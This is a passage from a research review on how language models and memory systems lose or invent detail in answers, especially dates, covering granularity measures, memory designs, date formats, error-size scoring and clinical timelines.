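Cohen and colleagues assume that models often give less detail than they have learned. For example, texts mention Obama with the United States far more often than with the hospital where he was born, so a model asked for his birthplace may name the country even if it has also learned the hospital. The PaLM 2 results suggest the opposite, since that model rarely gave coarse answers and often got details wrong. The first stage of training is risky for such a model because it teaches the finer answer without checking whether the model had already learned it. The researchers examined 200 of the trained models' mistakes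 and found that 13% were answers much longer than the original model's. They suspect that the models had learned to associate length with informativeness.

The GRANOLA QA paper assumes that the most informative correct answer is the best one. It presents this openly as a value judgement and notes that other users or applications may need something else.

### Granuscore: measuring granularity without reference answers

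GRANOLA QA needs an ordered list of answers for every question. In *Granuscore*, Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) used those lists to train a measure that works without them. It scores any text from 0 to 100, with lower scores for finer detail. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29. Replacing "San Diego" with "California" raises the score to 40, and replacing it with "the United States" raises it to 55.

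Granuscore relies on an existing language model that places specific concepts far from the centre of a mathematical space and general ones near it. A second program converts an expression's position, and its distances from 999 fixed reference points, into a score. For longer texts, Granuscore averages the scores of the people, places and things mentioned. It correctly ordered pairs of answers by specificity 89.0% of the time when both came from the same GRANOLA list, and 83.8% of the time when they could come from any list. The figures for GPT-4.1 mini were 81.6% and 76.8%, and counting words did no better than chance.

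Some of the inconsistency in the lists carries over to Granuscore. "England" occurs 487 times in the data, at every level from the finest to the coarsest, depending on the question. Its score is therefore an average over contexts and can't show whether "England" was detailed enough for a particular question.

Ellinger and colleagues applied the measure to 16,689 questions from four benchmarks, including SimpleQA, and to the replies of several open models. A language model assigned each reply one of SimpleQA's three grades.

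| Average Granuscore | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 70.1 | 65.4 | 67.2 |
| Reference answer | 59.4 | 45.8 | 48.7 |
| Model's reply | 69.6 | 66.0 | 72.5 |

Models did worse on questions with finer reference answers. Their wrong replies were more detailed on average than their correct ones, which fits the earlier finding that models supply details they don't know. Yet wrong replies were about 20 points coarser than the reference answers, while correct replies were about 10 points coarser. The size of this gap predicted errors only weakly. A randomly chosen wrong reply had a larger gap than a randomly chosen correct one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

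Part of the gap arises because the models could write up to five full sentences, which contain general words as well as the answer, while most reference answers were only a few words long. The exception is TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where the reference answers are longer and coarser and the models scored highest. Some of the difference between correct and wrong replies may therefore reflect which benchmark a question came from.

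The scores are also hard to interpret for dates. About a third of SimpleQA's answers are dates, but Granuscore was trained on lists that contain no "when" questions. Ellinger and colleagues do not test whether it ranks "21 July 2023" as finer than "July 2023".

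## Memory systems that lose the exact date

Sometimes a model gives only the month because its input didn't include the day. An assistant with a long history of chats can't reread all of them for every question. It stores them in some form, searches the store when a question arrives and passes the results to a language model, which writes the answer. A date can be lost at any of these steps.

In one LoCoMo chat, Caroline tells her friend Melanie on 8 May 2023 that she went to a support group "yesterday". A system needs both that word and the session date to work out that she went on 7 May. If it stores the remark without the session date, it can't work out the day. If it stores "Caroline attended a support group" next to the session date, the visit appears to have happened on 8 May. The files that come with LoCoMo include a short note on this remark that gives the time of the visit only as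 "recently", which is true but too vague to recover the day from.

### Lost at writing or missed by the search

A better search could find an exact date that the system stored but failed to retrieve. If the system never stored the date, it is lost unless someone kept the original chat. The user gets the same vague answer in both cases, so overall accuracy doesn't show developers which step to fix.

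*WhenLoss* (Yu, Lin and Wu, 2026) separated the information lost when a memory system writes from the information lost when it retrieves, by having the same models answer LongMemEval's 500 questions from different inputs. The models were right 53% of the time on average when given only the remarks that contain the evidence. They did worse when given everything in a system's memory, and the difference estimates the loss at writing. They usually did worse still when given only what the search returned, and that further drop is the loss at retrieval. The estimate of loss at writing is an upper limit, because the stored format may also be harder for a model to use.

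Each memory could hold 5,000 tokens, while the chats averaged 121,000. Four of the six existing designs clearly lost more points when writing to memory than when retrieving from it. GPT-5.2 was instructed to preserve names, dates and numbers in one set of summaries, but it still left out details, including specific dates. Those summaries lost about 10 points at writing and 8 at retrieval. The system that stored the original text lost the most at writing, 31 points. It deleted its oldest text whenever it ran out of room, so it ended up with about 4% of the chat.

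Other researchers put the main loss elsewhere. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) found that written notes lost information mainly when they were written, and retrieval caused only 6% of the shortfall. For retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches passages of the original text, retrieval caused 81%. In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) combined three ways of writing memories with three ways of searching them. On LoCoMo, accuracy varied by 20 points across search methods but by only 3 to 8 across writing methods. These results are compatible if the main loss depends on what a system stores and how much space it has. But they cover questions of all kinds, and dates are a special case.

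### Chunks, extracted facts and summaries

In *Fidelity Before Structure*, Tao An (2026) tested how accuracy changes when only the stored form differs. In one version of the system, a program cuts a transcript marked with session dates into overlapping 512-character chunks. In the other, GPT-4o-mini reads up to 40 turns at a time and writes down separate facts, each with a short quotation and a field for any time expression. In both versions, the system then searches the store, GPT-4o answers from the 15 best items, and GPT-4o-mini judges the answer.

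The table shows the share of correct answers for these two versions and several other systems. The second column covers LoCoMo's 321 temporal questions, and the third adds two other question types.

| What the answering model works from | Temporal questions | All 699 questions |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 62.3% | 59.9% |
| Verbatim chunks with session dates | 50.2% | 43.9% |
| Extracted facts | 31.2% | 28.0% |
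| Plain RAG with reranking | 16.5% | 30.5% |
| Plain RAG | 14.0% | 27.6% |
| GraphRAG | 7.5% | 13.0% |
| Rolling summaries | 0.9% | 5.7% |
| The last five turns | 0.3% | 5.0% |

Only the dated chunks and the extracted facts can be compared cleanly. GraphRAG, a Microsoft system, builds a network of people, things and relationships, then summarizes clusters within it. It indexes text in its own way, and its answers came from the weaker GPT-4o-mini, although the table gives the best of nine configurations. The rolling summaries, which condense the chat every 40 turns and keep the last five turns in full, led to correct answers on three of the 321 temporal questions.

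Plain RAG also stores the original text, yet it did worse on temporal questions than the extracted facts. Its chunks lack session dates, so the answering model can't tell which day "yesterday" refers to. It also retrieves fewer chunks, but that didn't hurt it on questions that combine several facts, where RAG with reranking scored 41.1% and the dated chunks scored 35.5%. The paper concludes that accuracy depends on how much source text the store keeps. But text with a relative date is of little use unless the store also keeps the session date.

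The scores could understate the loss if the judge accepted "May 2023" for 7 May. The judge's prompt in An's study calls for strict grading, with partial answers marked incorrect, but has no specific rule about dates. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 95 of 100 sampled answers, and the other five involved partial lists or differences in granularity. A second annotator was more lenient and accepted "2022" for "November 7, 2022". This leniency mostly favoured the chunks, so a more lenient judge would have widened the gap in this small sample.

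The extracted facts could have scored badly because the extractor was poor. To check this, An compared verbatim chunks with the official version of Mem0, the memory system from Chhikara and colleagues, and let Mem0 retrieve twice as many items. With GPT-4o-mini writing the answers, accuracy on temporal questions was 27.1% with Mem0 and 51.1% with the chunks. With GPT-4o doing both the extraction and the answering, the gap widened, with 19.3% for Mem0 and 59.2% for the chunks. Across four question types together, Mem0 was only 15 points behind in the GPT-4o run, so its weakness was mainly with time.

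### Where the dates went missing

An also sorted the 3,121 keywords missing from the fact-based system's wrong answers. About 465 of them (14.9%) were temporal details such as "last Tuesday", which An's analysis labels "temporal blindness". The percentage counts keywords rather than dates or questions, and one date can contain several keywords. An sorted the keywords using the answers alone, so the results can't show whether a date was lost when the system wrote the memory or when it retrieved it.

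A separate check of the store started with 147 questions that were answered correctly from the chunks but incorrectly from the facts. For 58 of them, the reference answer appears word for word in a single turn of the chat. That answer was missing from every stored fact in 17 cases, appeared only in copied text in 23, and was in the extracted facts but not in the final answer in 18. This count excludes most relative dates, because a turn that says "yesterday" doesn't contain "7 May 2023".

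A later version of the check, which did include relative dates, used a language model that accepts paraphrases. Of 115 questions, 85 had no adequate item among the closest matches in the store. This suggests that most of the loss happened when the system wrote to the store. However, the checking model read each item on its own, so an item containing "yesterday" could fail even if the answering model would also have seen the session date.

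The 19-point gap on temporal questions persisted when other parts of the system changed. Temporal accuracy was 30.2% with 60 facts per question instead of 15, and 49.2% with chunks that didn't overlap. Some of the overall gap comes from the size of the stored pieces, since chunks are longer than facts. When An cut the original text into short pieces and kept the prompt length the same, overall accuracy fell by 6.6 points, out of a 16.3-point gap in those runs.

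An extractor that stays close to the original text can keep most of the dates. One version rewrote every turn as short statements, leaving nothing out and changing little except to replace pronouns with names. With enough statements per question, it answered about 47% of the temporal questions correctly, compared with 53.9% for chunks and 30.8% for ordinary extracted facts in the same runs. Chunks also led on LongMemEval's temporal questions, 50.4% to 36.2%.

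All the main conversations in these tests are machine-written, and most of the figures come from single runs. The extraction prompt is a more serious limit for dates. It includes an instruction to keep dates exactly as written, but none to work out which day "yesterday" was. The 31.2% is therefore little evidence about extractors that work out such dates.

### The support group and the sunrise

One LoCoMo question in An's paper asks when Caroline went to the support group. The system with dated chunks found her original remark and answered "May 7, 2023". GraphRAG had merged the remark into a broader summary that mentioned the visit but not the day, and it replied that the specific date "is not provided".

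The second question is when Melanie painted a sunrise. GraphRAG again replied that there was no specific date and mentioned "last year". The system with extracted facts answered "8 May 2022", which An calls the exact date. According to the paper, the quotation stored with the fact had preserved the date.

The conversation, which appears in *locomo10 small*, a copy of part of the LoCoMo dataset, doesn't support the system's answer. On 8 May 2023, Melanie says, "I painted that lake sunrise last year!" She gives no day or month, and the reference answer is just 2022. The system probably subtracted one year from the date of the session.

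"8 May 2022" is therefore too precise. GraphRAG's reply is closer to what Melanie said, because she didn't give a specific date, but "last year" means 2022 only to someone who knows that she was speaking in 2023. The judge would probably mark "8 May 2022" as correct even though the memory system invented the day, because the judge's instructions penalize missing information and don't mention added detail.

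The extraction prompt also contains the answers to both questions. Its sample facts include attending the support group "on 7 May 2023" and "Painting a sunrise in 2022", and other samples match LoCoMo's answers about a camping trip and a charity race. An discloses that the samples draw on LoCoMo and reports a rerun with invented samples, in which temporal accuracy for the extracted facts was 29.6% instead of 31.2%. Any leak could only have raised the extracted facts' accuracy, so it doesn't explain why they did worse than the chunks.

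Some of LoCoMo's reference answers are wrong. On Thursday 25 May 2023, Melanie says she ran the charity race "last Saturday", which was 20 May. The reference answer is the Sunday before 25 May, which was the 21st, so a strict judge will penalize a system that gives the correct date.

### Resolving dates at writing time

Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood (2026), in *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory*, seem to have found the opposite. Their system also extracts facts, but its extractor is given the session date and uses it to replace relative expressions with calendar dates before storing the facts. For each question, the answering model receives the 20 best facts and the original turns that the top five came from. The comparison system searches chunks of the transcript instead. The two systems answered each question one after the other, using the same model,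 and the same judge graded both answers.

The system with extracted facts answered 71.7% of the 321 temporal questions correctly, and the chunk system answered 46.1% correctly. On 101 questions only the system with extracted facts was right, and on 19 only the chunk system was. The table shows four of the 101.

| Event asked about | Reference answer | Chunks | Extracted facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie's sunrise painting | 2022 | last year | 2022 |
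| Melanie's planned camping trip | June 2023 | next month | June 2023 |
| Caroline's picnic | The week before 6 July 2023 | yesterday | late June or early July 2023 |
| Caroline's school speech | The week before 9 June 2023 | the week before 25 May 2023 | early June 2023 |

"Next month" was a good description of when the trip would happen when Melanie mentioned it on 25 May 2023, but it is useless to someone who asks in December. The answer about the speech is also hard to use, and it is false. Caroline mentioned the speech on 9 June, but the model apparently attached the right phrase to 25 May, the date of the previous session.

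The judge also accepted some coarse answers, such as "late June or early July 2023", which could cover about three weeks, when the reference answer was a single week. The 71.7% therefore includes some answers that a stricter judge might reject.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. The chunks in An's study included session dates, whereas Edogun and colleagues say the text retrieved by their comparison system might not include the needed date. Without session dates, plain RAG did worse than extracted facts in An's study too. In both studies, the system that did better on temporal questions kept the event with the information needed to date it.

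Edogun and colleagues credit their lead on temporal questions to resolving dates early. That is plausible, but their system also supplies original turns, and chunks with session dates would have been a stronger baseline. The scores from the two studies aren't comparable because the studies used different answering models and judges.

### What each remedy costs

Developers can keep the original text, store dates in a separate field or resolve relative dates in the text of each memory. The table shows how each method could store the two remarks from 8 May 2023.

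| Method | Support group | Sunrise |
|---|---|---|
| Original text with session date | 8 May 2023: "I went to a LGBTQ support group yesterday" | 8 May 2023: "I painted that lake sunrise last year!" |
| Separate date field | Caroline attended a support group. Date: 2023-05-07 | Melanie painted a lake sunrise. Date: 2022 |
| Date resolved in the text | Caroline attended a support group on 7 May 2023. | Melanie painted a lake sunrise in 2022. |

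Keeping the original text is the safest choice because a better model can reread it later, but it also takes the most space. In An's tests, the chunk system cost 65% more per question than the one with extracted facts, although the cost per thousand correct answers was similar, at $12.50 for the chunk system and $11.90 for the other. The chunk system also declined only 6.5% of the 446 questions that couldn't be answered from the chats, while the system with extracted facts declined 15.0%.

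When a memory system keeps the original text, the answering model has to work out relative dates every time. *Chain-of-Memory* (2026) instructs its model to find the memory's timestamp, find the relative expression and calculate the date. In its example, a memory from 4 May 2022 contains "last year", and the answer is "last year before 4 May 2022". The wording is clumsy, but it adds the missing reference date without inventing a day.

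A separate field makes dates easy to search and sort. But if the field accepts only full dates, the system can't enter 2022 for the sunrise and has to leave the field empty or make up a day. In *Cognis*, each extracted fact can have an event date, which the system works out from the message's timestamp. For the message "I got promoted to Senior Engineer", it stores the event date 2024-05-08. The message doesn't say when the promotion happened, so this is probably the date of the message. A field that also accepts a year, a month or a range would avoid the problem. *Cognis* keeps the raw messages in a separate index, so the original wording is still available.

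Some information about time doesn't fit in a date field. *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (2026) gives the example of a Mem0 note that keeps a date but changes "working" to "works", which removes the hint that the situation might be temporary.

A system that resolves dates early calculates each date once, while the session date is available, and keeps its stored entries short. Edogun and colleagues' system retrieved 34% less context than the chunk system, even with the original turns attached.

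If a memory system makes a mistake when storing a fact, the mistake can become part of the record. *Memory Tax* (2026) describes an example from the memory system SimpleMem. On 20 May 2023, a user mentioned taking a walk a week earlier and noticing that goldfinches were returning. SimpleMem stored the walk and the sighting as separate facts. It dated the walk correctly but gave the sighting the time of the chat, down to the second. As a result, it later answered a question about elapsed time with three weeks instead of two. Plain RAG, which had the original remark, answered correctly.

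Extraction can lose wording too. In an example from Edogun and colleagues, a speaker calls a novel gripping, and their extractor keeps only that the speaker read it. They think such losses explain why their system scored 35.9% on LoCoMo's adversarial questions while the chunk system scored 50.4%. This evidence is doubtful, because many of those questions attribute one speaker's experience to the other. One asks what Caroline realized after her charity race, although Melanie ran it. An treats a refusal as the correct response to such questions and the stored answer as the mistake they are meant to induce. Edogun and colleagues counted the stored answer as correct, so they may have rewarded the chunk system for making that mistake.

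*DyadMem* (2026) reduces the risks of early resolution through its rules for writing memories. The writer must give a calendar date whenever the session date makes the conversion reliable, and can add it in brackets after the original expression, as in "yesterday (2026-06-08)". Vague expressions such as "recently" can stay, and the writer must never invent a date. An entry with both forms is slightly longer, but anyone can check the date against the speaker's words.

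Asking for dates in the prompt can help summaries keep many more of them. *The Sleeping Agent* (2026) tested a summarizing prompt that covered facts, relationships, decisions and plans but not times, and only 3.05% of temporal details survived. Adding one sentence that asked for times raised that to 62.39%. Accuracy rose by 31 points on 315 questions, with little harm to other kinds of question. The summaries that Yu and colleagues tested left out dates despite a similar instruction, perhaps because the model had to fit long chats into 5,000 tokens.

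Developers can also store extracted facts alongside the dated chunks. When An did this, temporal accuracy was 48.3%, close to the 50.2% for chunks alone. The extractor had no instruction to resolve relative dates, so adding facts with resolved dates might have worked better.

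## What coarse dates do to a timeline

When a memory system loses the day of an event, the loss matters more in a timeline than in the answer to a single question. Someone who asks when an event happened often needs only "July 2023", but people use timelines to see which event came first and how much time passed between two events.

We can work out the order of two coarsely dated events, and the gap between them, from the earliest and latest possible day of each. Event A certainly came before event B if A's latest possible day is before B's earliest. In that case, the shortest possible gap runs from A's latest day to B's earliest, and the longest from A's earliest day to B's latest. But if the two ranges overlap, the order is unknown, and both events may have happened on the same day.

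| Date of A | Date of B | Which came first | Days between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2023 | 21 July 2023 | A | 11 |
| 10 July 2023 | July 2023 | unknown | 0 to 21 |
| July 2023 | July 2023 | unknown | 0 to 30 |
| July 2023 | August 2023 | A | 1 to 61 |
| July 2023 | September 2023 | A | 32 to 91 |
| 2022 | 2023 | A | 1 to 729 |

Two events dated July 2023 may be up to 30 days apart, and the dates don't show which came first. If one is dated July and the other August, the order is clear, but the gap could be anywhere from one day to about two months. For any two different months, however far apart, the longest possible gap is about 60 days more than the shortest. That uncertainty is too large for someone checking whether two weeks passed, but it hardly matters over ten years.

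A coarse date can also discard information that the source contained. Suppose a council's minutes record that it voted two days after a public hearing, and that both took place in July 2023. A program that stores each event as "July 2023" loses their order and the two-day gap between them. It could keep both by storing "two days after the hearing" alongside the month of the vote.

### Deadlines

Suppose a tenant has 30 days to appeal against a decision and files the appeal on 15 August 2023. If the timeline dates the decision only to July 2023, a reader can't tell whether the appeal was in time. It was in time only if the decision came on or after 16 July, which covers 16 of the 31 possible dates. If the decision came on 10 July, for example, the last day to appeal was 9 August.

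For other filing dates, the month is enough. An appeal filed by 31 July is in time whichever day in July the decision came, and one filed after 30 August is late. Anyone with a coarse date can check this by working out the result for the first and last possible days. If the results agree, "July 2023" is precise enough for this deadline; otherwise, someone needs to find the exact day.

### When a date field fills the gap

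Many programs store dates in a field that requires a year, a month and a day. When such a program receives "July 2023", it may reject the answer, leave the field empty or fill in a day, often the first of the month. In that last case, the model's true answer is stored as 1 July 2023, which is false unless the event fell on that day.

The filled date also makes the timeline look more certain than it is. Two events dated only "July" seem to have happened on the same day, and an event dated "July" and one dated "August" seem to be exactly 31 days apart. The program sorts the "July" event ahead of one dated 3 July, even if it happened on the 21st. In the tenant's case, the program would calculate a deadline of 31 July and reject an appeal filed five days before the real deadline.

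No default day solves this. Filling in the last day of July would give a deadline of 30 August and could let a late appeal through. Filling in the first is cautious for a tenant planning when to file, because it gives the earliest possible deadline, but it could lead a clerk to reject an appeal that was filed on time.

Filled dates are also hard to find later, because a real 1 July looks the same as an invented one. They show up only when many dates are counted together. Wikidata's *Help:Dates*, a guide for the database's editors, gives February 2022 counts for some of its birth dates, with 23,879 births on 1 January, 10,999 on 2 January and 10,972 on 3 January. If the true number for 1 January was close to those for the next two days, more than half of the 1 January dates were not real birthdays.

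Software is only one source of these 1 January dates. Some people whose birthday is unknown have 1 January in their official papers, so an editor who enters that date is copying the record correctly. In other cases, a database stored a bare year as 1 January, or someone added the day while converting data for Wikidata. The guide tells editors to correct the conversion errors by changing the precision to the year.

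### Formats that store the precision

Wikidata stores a code with each date to show how much of the date is meaningful. The code is 9 for a year, 10 for a month and 11 for a day, with lower codes for decades, centuries and longer periods. If a date is precise only to the month, its day is normally 00.

The Library of Congress developed another solution, the Extended Date/Time Format (EDTF), with libraries and other cataloguing groups. The *Extended Date/Time Format (EDTF) Specification* (2019) allows a date to stop at the month or year, so no separate code is needed. The table compares both formats with an ordinary date field that fills gaps with the first day.

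| What is known | Ordinary date field | Wikidata | EDTF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | 2023-07-21 | 2023-07-21, precision 11 | 2023-07-21 |
| July 2023 | 2023-07-01 | 2023-07-00, precision 10 | 2023-07 |
| 2023 | 2023-01-01 | 2023-00-00, precision 9 | 2023 |
| 20 or 21 July 2023 | one of the two days | 2023-07-00, precision 10, with an earliest and a latest date | [2023-07-20,2023-07-21] |

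Wikidata's method works only if every program that reads a date also reads its precision code. One value in the guide, from the entry for the poet Adam Mickiewicz, is stored as 1838-01-01 with precision 9, which means the year 1838. A program that ignores the code will read it as 1 January 1838.

The zeros can cause errors too. Wikimedia, the organization behind Wikidata, warns in its documentation that some software libraries may turn 1952-00-00 into something like 31 December 1951. Even someone who needs only the year then gets the wrong one. Wikimedia's list of known bugs includes one titled "Some date inputs without a day are parsed as having a day". According to another entry, the same year can be stored in two encodings, which then look like conflicting values. One proposed remedy is to adopt EDTF.

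EDTF also distinguishes two meanings of a date range that people easily confuse. The interval 2023-07-01/2023-07-31 describes something that began on 1 July and ended on 31 July, such as an exhibition. The notation [2023-07-01..2023-07-31] means a single day somewhere in that month. Other marks show that a date is approximate (~), uncertain (?) or both (%).

Software can use such dates for calculations without inventing a day. The Python library *python-edtf* converts an EDTF date into a lower and an upper bound. For July 2023 these are 1 and 31 July, the two days needed to check the tenant's deadline. But if a model answers "21 July 2023" when its source gives only the month, any of these formats will store the guess as a full date.

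### Scoring the size of an error

Graders that only accept or reject an answer don't record how far it would shift an event on a timeline. SimpleQA Verified allows a margin around each number, but an answer just outside the margin scores the same as one that is far off. *Time to Revisit Exact Match* (Abbood, Meng and Collier, 2025) proposes scoring the size of the error instead.

The paper's first example has two questions. The first is how many hours before anaesthesia with halothane a patient should stop taking levodopa, and the stored answer is 8. The second is the time difference between two people in different time zones, which is 3 hours. Model A gets the first right but answers 5 to the second, an error of two hours. Model B gets the second right but answers 24 to the first, an error of 16 hours, which the paper's text describes as eight. Exact match gives both models 50%.

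In the levodopa question, a coarse time can also leave it unclear whether a medical deadline was met. Suppose the anaesthesia is at 07:00 and the patient's notes give the time of the last dose only as "yesterday". The dose could have been 31 hours earlier or just over seven. If the rule requires a gap of at least eight hours, a dose at 22:00 meets it but one at 23:30 doesn't.

To test their approach, Abbood and colleagues built TempAnswerQA, a set of 3,434 questions whose answers are all dates or durations. They took 1,737 from TempTabQA, which asks about tables in Wikipedia, and 1,697 from Test of Time, which uses invented facts and arithmetic problems. They labeled each question by whether the answer should be a date or a number of years, months, days or smaller units. The label sets the unit in which the scoring program measures error and records how precise the answer should be.

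They used two measures from forecasting. The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) compares the error with the size of the two numbers. For a correct value y and an answer ŷ, each question contributes

100% × |ŷ − y| / (|ŷ| + |y|).

The first measure gives an error of 25% for an answer of 5 instead of 3, and 50% for 24 instead of 8. It doesn't work for calendar dates, because a percentage of a date has no meaning. The second measure, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), works for dates. It divides the error by a measure of how much the correct answers to similar questions vary. A nine-year error is serious if those answers are usually close together and minor if they are spread over centuries.

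Abbood and colleagues tested six open models from 2024 and early 2025, and the models' ranking differed across the three measures. Llama 3.3 70B was best by exact match and Qwen2.5 14B by sMAPE. On the larger part of TempTabQA, without worked examples in the prompt, Llama got 74.6% of answers exactly right and Qwen 76.3%. Their sMAPE scores were much further apart, at 20.6% for Llama and 9.2% for Qwen.

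This difference may have little to do with time. sMAPE counts an answer as 100% wrong if the scoring program can't read it. With that prompt, the program could not read about 18% of Llama's answers to TempTabQA questions, compared with 2% of Qwen's. MASE has the opposite fault of leaving unreadable answers out. Llama 3.1 8B came last by exact match and second by MASE, but with the same prompt MASE left out 512 of its 1,737 TempTabQA answers. Abbood and colleagues suspect that the Llama models did well on MASE because they were not trained on synthetic data, but the missing answers could explain at least part of the result.

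The paper's findings on small errors are more convincing. In TempTabQA, 49.5% of wrong answers were off by exactly one unit, usually a year. In Test of Time, the share was 11.6%. Coarse dates can cause such errors. If a table gives only a birth year of 1980, the person could have been 42 or 43 at an event in 2023, but the benchmark stores only one of those ages as the answer. The paper doesn't report how many of these errors came from this ambiguity and how many from miscounting. In Test of Time, many of the off-by-one errors came from questions that don't make clear whether to count both the first and the last day.

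### Why an interval needs a different score

Both measures need a single value to compare with the correct one, but "July 2023" covers a whole month. If the correct date is 21 July, a program that treats the answer as 1 July will record an error of 20 days, while one that uses the middle of the month will record an error of five. The false answer "19 July 2023" is two days off, so it scores better than the correct month either way. Abbood and colleagues left out 115 questions whose answers were hard to score, including those whose correct answer was a range of dates.

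*Evaluating List Construction and Temporal Understanding capabilities of Large Language Models* (Dumitru, Venktesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced TLQA, a benchmark with time intervals in its answers. Its 1,655 main questions ask for lists with years attached. A typical question asks for every team a footballer has played for, and when.

Two scores compare the model's intervals with the correct ones, treating each interval as a set of years. Temporal Overlap is the share of the correct years that the answer includes. Temporal Jaccard divides the number of shared years by the number of years in either set, so it penalizes an interval that is too wide. In one example, the question is which teams David Beckham played for between 2000 and 2010. The expected entry for LA Galaxy is 2007–2010, and the model answered 2007–2012. The answer's overlap is 1 because it includes all four correct years,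 but its Jaccard score is 4/6, or 0.67. Beckham did play there until 2012, so the model's mistake was to ignore the question's 2010 limit.

GPT-4o mini, answering from memory with a few examples in the prompt, averaged 0.60 for overlap and 0.53 for Jaccard. When given the right Wikipedia table, it scored 0.95 and 0.94. Dumitru and colleagues found that models often made intervals too long or too short. The averages cover only the teams and positions that the model named, so an incomplete list can still score well on both measures.

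The same two scores can also be used for dates given to the day. The next table compares them with the size of the error when the correct date is 21 July 2023.

| Answer | Error if read as the first day | Error from the middle | Overlap | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | 0 days | 0 days | 1 | 1 |
| 19 July 2023 | 2 days | 2 days | 0 | 0 |
| July 2023 | 20 days | 5 days | 1 | 0.03 |
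| 2023 | 201 days | 19 days | 1 | 0.003 |

Jaccard ranks the four answers sensibly for someone who wants the day but doesn't want a false one. But it gives zero to every false date, whether it is off by two days or two years. A fuller score would include whether the interval contains the correct date, how wide the interval is and, if it misses, by how much.

TLQA records only years, which limits how a correct answer can be used. It lists Beckham at Manchester United until 2003 and at Real Madrid from 2003 to 2007. Those years alone don't show which team he belonged to on a given day in 2003, and they are consistent with a stay in Madrid of anywhere from just over three years to almost five.

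### Timelines from clinical notes and security logs

Doctors write much of a patient's history in free text, with phrases such as "three days before admission" or "quit smoking 7 years ago". Researchers use language models to turn these notes into dated events. One recent study converts every time to hours, while another records how precise each date is.

Noroozizadeh and Weiss (2025), in *Reconstructing Sepsis Trajectories from Clinical Case Reports using LLMs*, used a language model to process 2,139 published reports about patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model gives each event one number, the hours before or after admission, so a three-day history of fever becomes −72. The number has the same form whether the source gave an exact time or a rough one.

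The evaluation reports how often the model puts a random pair of events in the right order, the median error in hours, and a score that counts errors on a logarithmic scale. It sets no tolerance within which a time counts as correct. The logarithmic score suits timelines of mixed length because being a day off matters more for an event yesterday than for one ten years ago. Clinicians annotated 3,229 events in 40 reports for comparison. GPT-5 found 93% of them, ordered 96.5% of pairs correctly and had a median error of four hours. Llama 3.3 70B ordered 90.8% of pairs correctly, with a median error of 24 hours.

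A model can put events in the right order even when it gets their times wrong. Noroozizadeh and Weiss point out that research into causes needs the right order, while forecasting needs precise times. The ordering score covers only the events that the model found. When Noroozizadeh and Weiss removed the worked examples from Llama's prompt, its ordering score rose to 94.0%, but the share of events it found fell from 76% to 64%.

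A check of 1,517 events from two models found no invented medical findings. The more common failure was attaching the wrong time to a real finding, especially when the report was vague about how long something lasted. Asking Llama for the end of each event's time range as well as its start didn't consistently improve the results. For an older set of 20 hospital summaries whose annotators had given intervals, the study used the start of each interval as the correct time, which resembles filling in the first of the month when only the month is known. Because every event gets a number for its time, the study has no count of missing or coarse times.

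*CliniCIRCA* (Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2026) preserves the precision of dates in discharge summaries that hospital doctors wrote for patients with mental health diagnoses. Its prompt tells the model to give a day, a month or only a year, depending on what the source supports, because "a wrong date is worse than a coarse one". The model also marks each date as exact or approximate. It uses separate labels for events from before admission that it can't date and for the few events whose timing is completely unclear.

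The scoring rules count a date as wrong if it is coarser or more precise than the notes support, such as May when they support 9 May, or 9 May when they support only May. Reviewers record these as separate errors, "date_too_coarse" and "date_too_precise", and have other codes for false and missing dates. But the score doesn't follow the principle in the prompt. Dates that are too coarse and dates that are false both get half a point, as long as the exact or approximate label is right.

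Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 15,891 events from 52 summaries. Human reviewers, guided by two clinicians, checked them all and found 608 timing errors (3.8%). Although the error rate per event was low, 50 of the 52 timelines contained at least one error. In 175 cases, the model dated something that should have had no date, such as a drug the patient was already taking at home, so invented precision was a substantial part of the problem in this study. The text doesn't give the reviewers' count of dates that were too coarse or missing.

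An LLM judge reported almost the same total, 602 errors, but many of them were different. It missed 169 of the 175 invented dates. Of the 200 errors that only the judge reported, 56 were dates it considered too coarse and 80 were date ranges it considered wrong. Zhang and colleagues conclude that expert review is still necessary for rare errors of this kind.

A later step turns the events into a readable summary, where a coarse date can mislead. If a procedure took place on an unknown day of a hospital stay, the model gives the whole stay as its date, for example 6 to 10 January. The summary instructions then require "Approximately from" before the first date and "to" before the last, so a reader could easily conclude that the procedure lasted five days. The brackets in EDTF would have distinguished a procedure on one unknown day in that range from one that lasted the whole range.

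The same problem occurs in security logs on a much shorter scale. *SoK* (2026), a review of how intrusion detection systems handle time, covers seven LLM agents that investigate attacks on computers. These agents treat the time of an event as text, and one of them, OCR-APT, shortens timestamps to the second. Two events within the same second can't be ordered by those timestamps, just as two events dated only "July" can't be ordered by date. Full timestamps don't always show the order either, because the clocks on two machines may disagree. The review lists no limit on that difference for these agents.

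### Evidence of harm

None of these studies traces a missed deadline, a wrong dose or any other harm to a coarse date. Abbood and colleagues mention earlier work on pharmacy instructions, where ordinary text scores can't distinguish acceptable errors from lethal ones. That is a good reason to measure errors differently, but it doesn't show how often coarse dates cause harm. Zhang and colleagues say that a wrong date for self-harm or medication is riskier than one for a laboratory value, yet they weight both equally in their scores. They worked with old hospital records, and Noroozizadeh and Weiss say that their own collection is for research, not for use in care.

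Researchers could estimate the risk before it causes a real error by taking case files with full dates, cutting each date to the month, and repeating the check from the tenant's appeal for every deadline. The share of deadlines that can no longer be decided would show how often the missing day matters. Repeating the check with every date set to the first of the month would show how often software reaches the wrong decision without flagging any uncertainty.

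## Models that answer less precisely when they are unsure

Zhang and colleagues, who built timelines from psychiatric discharge summaries, told their model to give a coarser date whenever the notes did not support a full one. A model that answers from memory has no notes to check, so it has to base the level of detail on its own confidence. Instructing it to do so may not be enough. When Ellinger and Groh told four open models to give a broader answer if they were unsure of the details, the smallest, LFM2.5, got 13.8% of its dates right both with and without the instruction. In the same November 2026 paper, they trained the models to choose the level of detail themselves.

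### Training on what twenty answers share

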